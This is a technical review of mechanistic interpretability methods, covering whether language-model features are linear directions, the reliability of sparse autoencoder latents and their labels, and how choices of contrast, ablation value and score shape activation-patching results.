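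There is good evidence that some concepts have directions. Linear probes succeed for many concepts, and adding a direction to the activations (steering) often changes behaviour in the expected way. Other concepts don't fit this pattern. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the units that researchers intervene on, reports that nonlinear probes often extract concepts more easily than linear ones, and that nonlinear methods tend to erase them better.

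The best-known counterexample to the idea that a feature is a single direction is the days of the week. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models represent them as seven points around a circle in a plane. A single direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a line, although they are neighbours. On the circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so moving forward three days is a rotation of about 154 degrees.

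One could describe the circle as seven directions in superposition, but their overlap would carry information, whereas in the plural, French and cooking example it is noise that the network has to filter out. The large overlap between Monday and Tuesday (a dot product of 0.62) places them next to each other on the circle.

The shape also matters for interventions. Suppose a researcher steers an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday and stops halfway. The activation is then only 0.22 of the circle's radius from the centre, far from the point for any day, and a strange output would be weak evidence of how the model normally handles dates. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2026 that describe other features as low-dimensional curved surfaces, or manifolds, and the same caution applies to those features.

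Whether the circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on the definition of a feature. The circle refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. It is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' definition, because it lies in a plane, which is a subspace, and with Barez and colleagues' definition, because it is a geometric structure. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation counts as linear depends on which features one chooses. If defenders of the hypothesis can redefine the features after each counterexample, no experiment can count against it.

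### Do networks consist of features?

The most sustained criticism on this point is *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) by Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who was not writing on its behalf. Smith separates a weak linear hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He considers the weak version well supported. Those who hold the strong version often also assume *monosemanticity*, meaning that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both held, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe the network completely. Some researchers hoped to make models safe by compiling such a list and checking it for anything dangerous.

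Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts for the directions to represent. For example, "greyhound" could be a separate concept or a variation on "dog". A network that represents coloured shapes might use three directions for colours and three for shapes. An analyst who fits too many directions could instead find nine, one for each combination, and miss how the network composes colour and shape.

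He also argues that a direction's meaning comes from its use in the network and may vary from one circuit to another. For example, in small language models, he found SAE latents that appeared to act as noun-number features in circuits for relative clauses. Many of these latents had a more specific role on the texts that activated them most strongly. An analyst looking only at those texts would not have labelled them "plural subject", although that is what they contributed to the circuit. Other directions might have no meaning in terms of the input, such as one that counts how many times an internal procedure has repeated.

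The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the mental board is as hard as choosing one on the real board, so the explanation must eventually end in processes that simply produce good moves. Smith applies this argument to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero ranks move A above move B because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no place in the system that represents the reasons for that ranking. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. He offers the example as proof that knowledge can be tacit, which leaves open how much of a language model's knowledge is.

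Readers who replied to the post asked how anyone could test the strong hypothesis. If a network's directions make no sense to people, the hypothesis might be false, or it might be true of features that people cannot understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but does not reduce to directions would count as evidence against it, and cited the circular representation of the days of the week. Another reader thought that MLP layers, being nonlinear, were already a counterexample. This depends on whether the hypothesis covers only the quantities that a network computes with or also the computations. If it covers only the quantities, nonlinear layers do not contradict it, but a list of features then leaves out much of what the network does. In a third reply, a reader defended directions on theoretical grounds, arguing that where a network has to make a yes-or-no decision,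 one direction is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He had come to think that an infinite regress was fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, how does the feature understand it? A defender can answer that the plural direction need not understand anything, because it works if later weights respond to it by raising "are" over "is". But this answer explains the feature by its function, as Smith recommends. He finds it more defensible, though still doubtful, that networks compute mainly with directions that may have no human meaning.

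In a localisation study, the dispute matters mostly for interpreting negative results. Finding a plural-subject direction with a real effect is informative whether or not the strong hypothesis is true. Failing to find a deception direction would be reassuring only if the model could not deceive without one. Smith makes the same distinction between looking for examples of worrying behaviour and trying to guarantee that there are none.

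### Human concepts and real features

Researchers who find a direction that has an effect still have to decide what it represents. Williams and colleagues connect this to the theory of content, in which philosophers try to explain what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The plural direction, for example, might represent plural subjects, nouns that end in "s", or anything that makes "are" likely, and these go together in most English sentences. Researchers can separate them by testing "The children" (plural without a final "s"), "The news" (singular with a final "s") and "You" (which takes "are" even when it refers to one person).

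*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three conditions from Harding (2023). An activation represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the representation can be wrong. A direction that has no effect on the model's output fails the second condition. Under the third, the researcher's label for a direction determines what counts as an error. For example, a model might continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are" because "cabinets" activated the plural direction. This is an error if the direction is labelled "plural subject", since the subject is "key", but not if it is labelled "whatever makes 'are' likely".

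Human labels can also be wrong. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. In 2023 researchers proposed that it tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white. Others later found that it tracked "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so its representation of the board switched with every turn. This concept was easy to understand once somebody had thought of it, but there may be others that nobody ever thinks of. Barez and colleagues therefore define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, with or without a human description.

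Philosophers of science disagree over whether an explanation's success shows that the features in it are real. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends realism with the *no-miracles argument*, which is that it would be a miracle if a theory worked so well while describing things that don't exist. This argument is weak when two different sets of features work equally well, because success then gives no reason to favour either set.

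Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as an organism, a set of organs and a collection of cells, without asking which description is the real one. Similarly, when an analyst trains a larger SAE, one latent may split into several narrower ones. Researchers have treated this as a failure to find the true features. On the pluralist view, it may be a change in the level of description, and the better level is the one that gives better predictions and interventions for the analyst's purpose. Joshi and colleagues take an intermediate position. They argue that different sets of features may express the same underlying structure, just as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same plane, and that evidence can establish this structure rather than any one set of features.

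Pluralism lets analysts reasonably disagree about whether to treat "dog" or "greyhound" as the unit, but it doesn't make every description acceptable. Claims about what an intervention will do can still be false. For example, if two analysts disagree about whether removing a direction will make the model prefer "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", one of them is wrong.

### Matching the unit to the question

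Mueller and colleagues also make the choice of unit depend on the purpose. They call the units *mediators*, as in causal mediation analysis, and compare the main types.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, or its attention or MLP part | Few to test | Carries many concepts, so explains little |
| Attention head | Easy to list; moves information between positions | Usually has several roles |
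| Neuron | Fine-grained and easy to list | Often polysemantic |
| Set of neurons | Can capture a concept that neurons share | n neurons form 2ⁿ sets |
| Direction | Often matches a single concept | Infinitely many; finding one usually requires a probe, SAE or other added model |
| Subspace of several dimensions | Can capture a variable that no single direction does | Usually needs labelled data or a hypothesis |
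| Nonlinear structure | Can capture cases such as the circle of days | Few methods exist for finding one |

If the aim is only to locate a behaviour, they think testing every layer, head or neuron may be enough. In the grammatical-number study, that could mean patching each layer in turn.

A researcher may already have a hypothesis, for instance that the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural as one variable and uses it to choose the verb form. Testing this requires a unit that could hold such a variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest a subspace, which distributed alignment search (DAS) can find by learning a rotation of the activations. DAS can only test variables that somebody has proposed. In the Othello case, a search for "black" and "white" would not by itself have suggested "mine" and "my opponent's".

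One survey recommends starting with directions from an unsupervised method, such as an SAE, when explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis. This requires more compute, someone has to label the results, and the directions may not reflect how the model computes. The survey cites one direct comparison, from 2024, in which ablating SAE latents was significantly more effective than ablating neurons. It predicts a smaller difference for coarse units such as layers, but notes that there is little evidence on which unit suits which use.

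Mueller and colleagues were confident that better units remained to be discovered, and suggested looking for groups of components that span several layers. Newer proposals differ. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that a list of features omits how the network combines them, and proposes to capture this "feature integration" as a second kind of information in the same activations. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found fairly interpretable units among the hidden neurons of MLP layers. These neurons typically far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Researchers can test them without training anything, so trying them in the grammatical-number study before fitting an SAE would take little effort.

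## Checking whether learned features are usable units

If no neuron or attention head works as a unit for "plural subject", a researcher can train an SAE on the model's activations and look for the concept among its latents. But an SAE will produce latents from any activations, even those of an untrained network, so researchers need to check a latent before they build an experiment on it.

### Training an SAE and labelling its latents

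An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. From an activation x, the encoder computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each latent i, which is zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

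The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Multiplying each latent's strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

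The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strengths of its latents, which is called *shrinkage*. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 should have strength 2, and λ is 1. The SAE minimises (2 − f)² + f, where f is the latent's strength, and this is lowest at f = 1.5. Newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active latents in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its strength is below that threshold.

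All these designs train the SAE to use few latents, which can make it learn the wrong ones. In the earlier two-neuron example, a French sentence with a plural subject had the activation (1, 0), the sum of a plural direction and a French direction. An SAE could reconstruct this activation using one latent for each direction, both at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. It could reconstruct it equally well using a single latent for "plural subject in French" that points along (1, 0), with a penalty of only λ. If such sentences are common, training will favour the combined latent even though the network represents the two concepts separately.

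To label a trained latent, researchers run the model on many texts, select the ones that activate the latent most, and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. They can then score the label by giving it to a language model and asking it to predict which new texts will activate the latent.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the approach worked on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. To check the labels of a few latents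 picked for their straightforward meanings, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the activating texts from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). When they changed latents' strengths, the model's output often changed to match.

These results made SAEs the field's main hope for a while, but Templeton and colleagues also reported problems. In their largest SAE, 65% of latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. They said that their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations.

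Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind causal claims about latents: the SAE has recovered the model's own directions, the latents have no simpler parts, each stands for a single concept, and no relevant latent is missing. They found that *Scaling Monosemanticity* stated none of them formally. Several studies since 2025 have tested these assumptions.

### Changing the size of the SAE

If SAEs recovered the model's own units, a larger SAE should find the same latents as a smaller one, plus some more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with eight SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. An improvement meant that the latent carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while a worse reconstruction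 meant that the combined SAE was counting the same information twice. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they classified a latent as new if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (1 is identical, 0 is perpendicular).

In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the SAE with 768, although Lin and Liu describe the study as finding that about a third were missing. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%. One unmatched latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

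The remaining 879 latents outnumber the 768 in the smaller SAE, so some of them must share a match, as one would expect if some broad latents had split (*feature splitting*). Splitting may help, as in Barez and colleagues' example of a latent for "bank" that divides into investment banks and river banks. But it means that ablating "the" latent for a concept removes more or less depending on the size of the SAE.

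Leask and colleagues also found latents that seemed to combine several from a smaller SAE, like the "plural subject in French" latent above. To look for the parts, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a first one. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the latent's own description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the first SAE's directions. The Einstein latent can therefore be divided, but GPT-2 may still use it as a single unit.

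Another fault, *absorption*, makes a latent unreliable as a detector. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for "starts with S" is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The SAE therefore needs only one active latent for "short" instead of two. A researcher who ablated the "starts with S" latent would see no effect on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of that word. Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the latent doesn't.

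### Changing the random seed

In the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For one with 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

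Some unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on new text. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. An analyst who used only the other SAE would probably have missed this latent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, preprint, June 2026). The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

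| Comparison | Model and SAE | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, SAEs of equal size | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents | about 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, TopK, 32,768 latents | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 30% |

The figures are not directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, while the other two studies compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and that agreement fell as SAEs grew. If agreement keeps falling with size, the large SAEs that researchers would want for today's models may be the least reproducible.

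Gerasimov and colleagues then tested what the unstable latents contribute. They switched off groups of each kind, using four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. These effects are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter for a rare behaviour. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns: the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

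The unstable latents differed from seed to seed but occupied much the same subspace. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. In such a case, a claim about the whole subspace could be reproducible even when claims about individual latents are not. A researcher can test this by ablating the subspace rather than one latent at a time.

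### Describing the latents of a random network

A good description score does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned. In the preprint *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and, as a control, on versions of those models with randomly set weights. The two sets of SAEs had similar description scores and reconstruction measures in many settings.

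Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a latent can respond to the word "coffee" and receive an accurate label. That label reflects a regularity in the text, not something the network learned. Nothing comparable would make a random network's activations similar for "coffee" and its Japanese translation, so a latent that responds to both is better evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how abstract latents are and running a random network as a routine baseline.

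The latents of trained models may still be meaningful despite this result, but a high average description score can't establish that they are, because a network with nothing to explain can also get a high score.

### The coffee latent that responded to coffins

A label that describes a learned latent fairly well may not predict the effect of changing that latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, preprint, January 2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

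They partly succeeded. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the latent.

A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", so it was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed the latent, the model used other words, such as "casket". The effect of steering therefore matched what activated the latent, and the label described both incorrectly. Anyone who had suppressed this latent to stop the model discussing coffee would have changed how it wrote about funerals.

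Other labels failed differently. A latent labelled as referring to climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "We drank poison". Layer 18 had five coffee latents, so the researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured which latents were active. The intended latent was the most active for only two of the five sets. Splitting may explain the overlap. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into eleven in the largest.

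Ronge and colleagues chose their examples, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of labels is wrong. Some of their evidence about steering is also weak. When they slightly strengthened a tennis latent, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only when they strengthened the latent further. They generated the text by random sampling with one fixed seed, and a small disturbance can change which word the model samples. The "coff" result is more convincing because the activations and the intervention support the same conclusion.

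Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus more on how manipulating a latent changes the output and less on what the latent represents. They point to evidence in *Scaling Monosemanticity* itself, where a gradient-based estimate of a latent's influence predicted the effect of ablating it much better than the latent's activation did.

### Measuring how clear a theme is

The coffee cases depended on people reading examples. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate part of this work for image models. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the images that most activate a unit (a neuron or an SAE latent), crops each to the relevant part, and passes the crops to CLIP. CLIP is a separate model that turns images and text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together.

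One of the resulting measures is *clarity*, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the unit's top examples. For n examples with vectors v₁ to vₙ, it is

clarity = (sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a unit's top three images show an espresso, a latte and a bag of coffee beans. If the similarity is 0.9 for the two drinks, 0.7 for the espresso and the beans, and 0.8 for the latte and the beans (invented figures), the clarity is the mean of the three, (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.8. If a picture of a coffin replaced the beans, with a similarity of 0.1 to the espresso and 0.2 to the latte, the clarity would fall to (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, which would alert a researcher to a second theme.

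However, the score depends on which examples activate the latent most strongly. Coffee is a more common subject than coffins, so the three strongest examples for a "coff" latent might all be about coffee. An equivalent score for text would then be high, even though the latent also responds to coffins.

A clear theme also doesn't show that a unit has a causal role, because the clarity score depends only on inputs. A unit that responds only to coffee would have the same score even if later layers didn't use it. Conversely, a plural-subject latent could have a low score and still control whether the model writes "is" or "are", because sentences with plural subjects may be about keys, dogs or elections, which would be far apart in a space organised by topic. Dreyer and colleagues calculate a unit's relevance to a prediction separately.

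### Treating latents as hypotheses

Most of these critics would keep using SAEs. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. On this view, researchers can use a latent to form a hypothesis, and whether the model has a matching unit matters only once somebody claims that it does. I find this limited defence persuasive. Both coffee labels in the Llama study were reasonable guesses. Simple tests supported the one in layer 18 and showed that the one in layer 29 was wrong.

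Barez and colleagues propose tests for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, which are easy to apply to a latent that may represent plural subjects. The latent passes the necessity test if ablating it after "The keys to the cabinet" lowers the model's preference for "are" over "is". It passes the sufficiency test if activating it after "The key to the cabinet" raises that preference. It passes the specificity test if neither change affects anything unrelated to number. A failed necessity test is the hardest to interpret, because absorption or a duplicate latent could hide a concept that the model does use.

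Newer training methods reduce some of the faults but sometimes make something else worse. TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage, yet in Paulo and Belrose's comparison they were less stable across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, started a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as usual, but the method was tested on GPT-2 and requires training several SAEs first. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that retrains the language model together with its SAE and keeps the latents' directions nearly perpendicular. This makes it easier to recover a unique set of latents, but they belong to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original. Barez and colleagues also report that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably improve performance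 on practical tasks.

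## Patching activations: inputs, replacements, direction and score

To test whether a latent, neuron, head or whole layer is necessary or sufficient for the choice of "are", a researcher first has to choose a contrasting input, a replacement value, the run in which to make the replacement, and a score. Each choice can change which components appear to matter.

### The procedure and the formula

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made what they believed was the first systematic comparison of these choices. Their version of activation patching takes three runs: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and a second corrupted run in which they replace one component's activation with its value from the clean run. As in Asiaee's formula, the patching effect is the share of the gap between the first two scores that the replacement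 closes:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The effect is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. The rest of this section uses these invented numbers.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, values can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can push the model further from the clean score or overshoot it. The ratio becomes unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is small. If the corrupted prompt scored 2.9 instead of −1.0, a stray change of 0.1 would count as complete restoration.

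### The contrasting input

Because a patch only finds processing that differs between the two prompts, the contrast determines what the experiment can find. Here are three contrasts for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Contrasting prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | The right name, and whether it came first or second |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | The right name, but not its place in the order |
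| Alice and Bob … Carol gave | All the names, and the fact that one of them appears twice |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a similar list. They advise starting with small changes, which help narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions.

The result also depends on which word the researcher changes. In the published circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, three heads called *name movers* copy a name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the giver, but when they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

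Instead of using a second sentence, a researcher can add random noise to the vectors of the key words, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, using 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With noise, the effect of restoring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, the pattern behind the claim that these layers retrieve facts. The peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words, depending on how many layers they restored at once, and with swapped words it was hardly visible. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

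Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information, and looked for signs of this in the name task. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention. After a swap, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged, but after noise the heads divided their attention between the two names (26% and 21%). The researchers then restored a group of earlier heads that tell the name movers which name to avoid. This closed the whole gap after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

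They therefore recommend swapping words where possible and using noise only when no similar word has the same number of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the effect of noise depends heavily on its strength. With slightly less noise than Meng's team used, the model can still give the right answer.

The contrast can also come from an existing dataset or a second model instead of a rewritten sentence. Reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them, are trained on datasets that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses these pairs as its clean and corrupted inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) keeps the input fixed and contrasts two models, inserting activations from a specialised model into the base model. This can show where the specialised behaviour takes effect.

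### The replacement value

In the procedure above, the replacement comes from the paired prompt. Without a pair, a researcher can ablate the component, which means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. There are four common choices for this value. Suppose that along one direction a head outputs 6 when a name appears twice and 4 when it doesn't.

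**Zero ablation** sets the output to 0. This removes the signal, but also the 5 or so that the head contributes on every input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that zero ablation makes more sense for an SAE latent, whose normal resting value is zero. Zeroing a head or an MLP layer can exaggerate its importance. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a cut-down model needed more components to keep its performance when the researchers set the other components to zero than when they set them to their means.

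**Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which here is 5 if both cases are equally common. This keeps the constant contribution, but the head never outputs 5. For the days of the week, which lie on a circle, the mean would be the centre, which represents no day.

**Resample ablation** replaces the head's output with its output on another input, so the replacement is a value the head really produces. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues prefer swapping activations between inputs for this reason. The result depends on which input supplies the value, so one replacement is rarely enough.

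A resampled value can also give later layers wrong information, rather than just removing the right information, as when the head outputs 4 even though a name appears twice. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this *spoofing* and proposes a fourth method, **optimal ablation**, which uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. Resampling can't do better, because its loss is averaged over many replacement values, and at least one of them, used as a constant, must do as well as that average. Researchers have to search for the best constant by gradient descent.

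Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without the component's information, which suits a general estimate of importance. Replacing the activation with one from a paired prompt shows how much the output depends on a particular difference between the prompts, such as who gave the drink. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired prompts in most situations because an ablation affects the output if the component matters for anything in the prompt, including the fact that it is in English.

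Any of these replacements can give later layers a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces. *reward-lens* names zero ablation as a particular risk. The preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether such an intervention still works through the model's normal mechanism.

### The score

The 0.5 in the example depends on using the logit difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model only ever considers "Mary" and "John". The same three runs then give different results under three common scores:

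| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 95% | 27% | 73% | 68% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.07 | 0.17 | 84% |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is a token's probability in the clean run and q is its probability in the run being compared with it.

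Probability exaggerates changes near the middle of its range and compresses them near the ends. Raising the logit difference by 2 adds 46 percentage points to the probability if it starts at −1, but fewer than 2 points if it starts at 4. This affected where Zhang and Nanda located factual recall. They added up the effects of patching MLP layers at the last word of the subject and did the same for the words in the middle of the subject. Measured by probability, the last word's total was 4.33 times as large as the middle words' total. Measured by logit difference, it was only 1.22 times as large, which is much weaker evidence that recall happens at the last word.

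Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Two heads in the published circuit, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, too small to stand out from the other heads, although it did stand out when they measured logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability was only 0.0005 and neither head stood out.

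The logit difference can rise even when a patch only damages the model. A patch that left the model unable to tell the names apart would move the score in the corrupted run from −1.0 to 0, and the formula would count this as restoring a quarter of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately.

KL divergence covers the whole output and treats any departure from the clean run as an error. This is useful when there are negative heads, because an analyst who finds half the helpful heads and leaves out all the harmful ones can otherwise seem to have explained the behaviour completely. But KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift between "the" and "a". Accuracy, by contrast, changes only when the top answer changes, so it can lead an analyst to attribute the whole behaviour to whichever component causes that change.

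Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as the score and advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but suggest calculating several scores, which takes little extra work once the runs are done.

A researcher who wants to know how a component gets its information can use its activation as the score. Mueller did this for an SAE latent that helps Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continue numbered lists. In an earlier circuit, the latent had no inputs because nothing before it had a large enough effect on the final answer. Using the latent's activation as the score, Mueller found latents for individual numbers, for sequences of numbers and for increasing sequences, each contributing to the next.

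### Restoring and corrupting

The three-run procedure restores a component in a corrupted run, which researchers call *denoising*. The Mary and John experiment at the start of this report instead corrupted a component in a clean run, which is called *noising*. For noising, the formula becomes (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted), and an effect of 1 means the patch removed the behaviour entirely.

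The two patching directions often give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C directly affects the output. In the clean run A and B are both 1, and in the corrupted run both are 0.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
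| C = A OR B | C rises from 0 to 1 | C stays at 1 |

In the AND circuit, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted. A researcher who only restores components will therefore miss both A and B. In the OR circuit, restoring A recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works, so a researcher who only corrupts components will miss both.

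Restoring a component therefore tests something close to sufficiency, and corrupting it tests something close to necessity. Both results depend on the rest of the run. A component sufficient to restore "Mary" still relies on everything the two prompts share, and one that is necessary with these prompts and this replacement may be dispensable with others.

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, treats an unchanged output after restoring a component as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND circuit is a counterexample, because restoring A alone does not change the output even though A carries half of the information that C needs.

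A component can also pass the restoring test because its activation reflects earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer makes "Prize" more likely when both words are present there. Restoring the neuron fully restores the behaviour, because its stored activation was computed from the clean head output and both clean words. Restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. The restoring test alone would suggest that a single neuron stores the association between "Nobel Peace" and "Prize".

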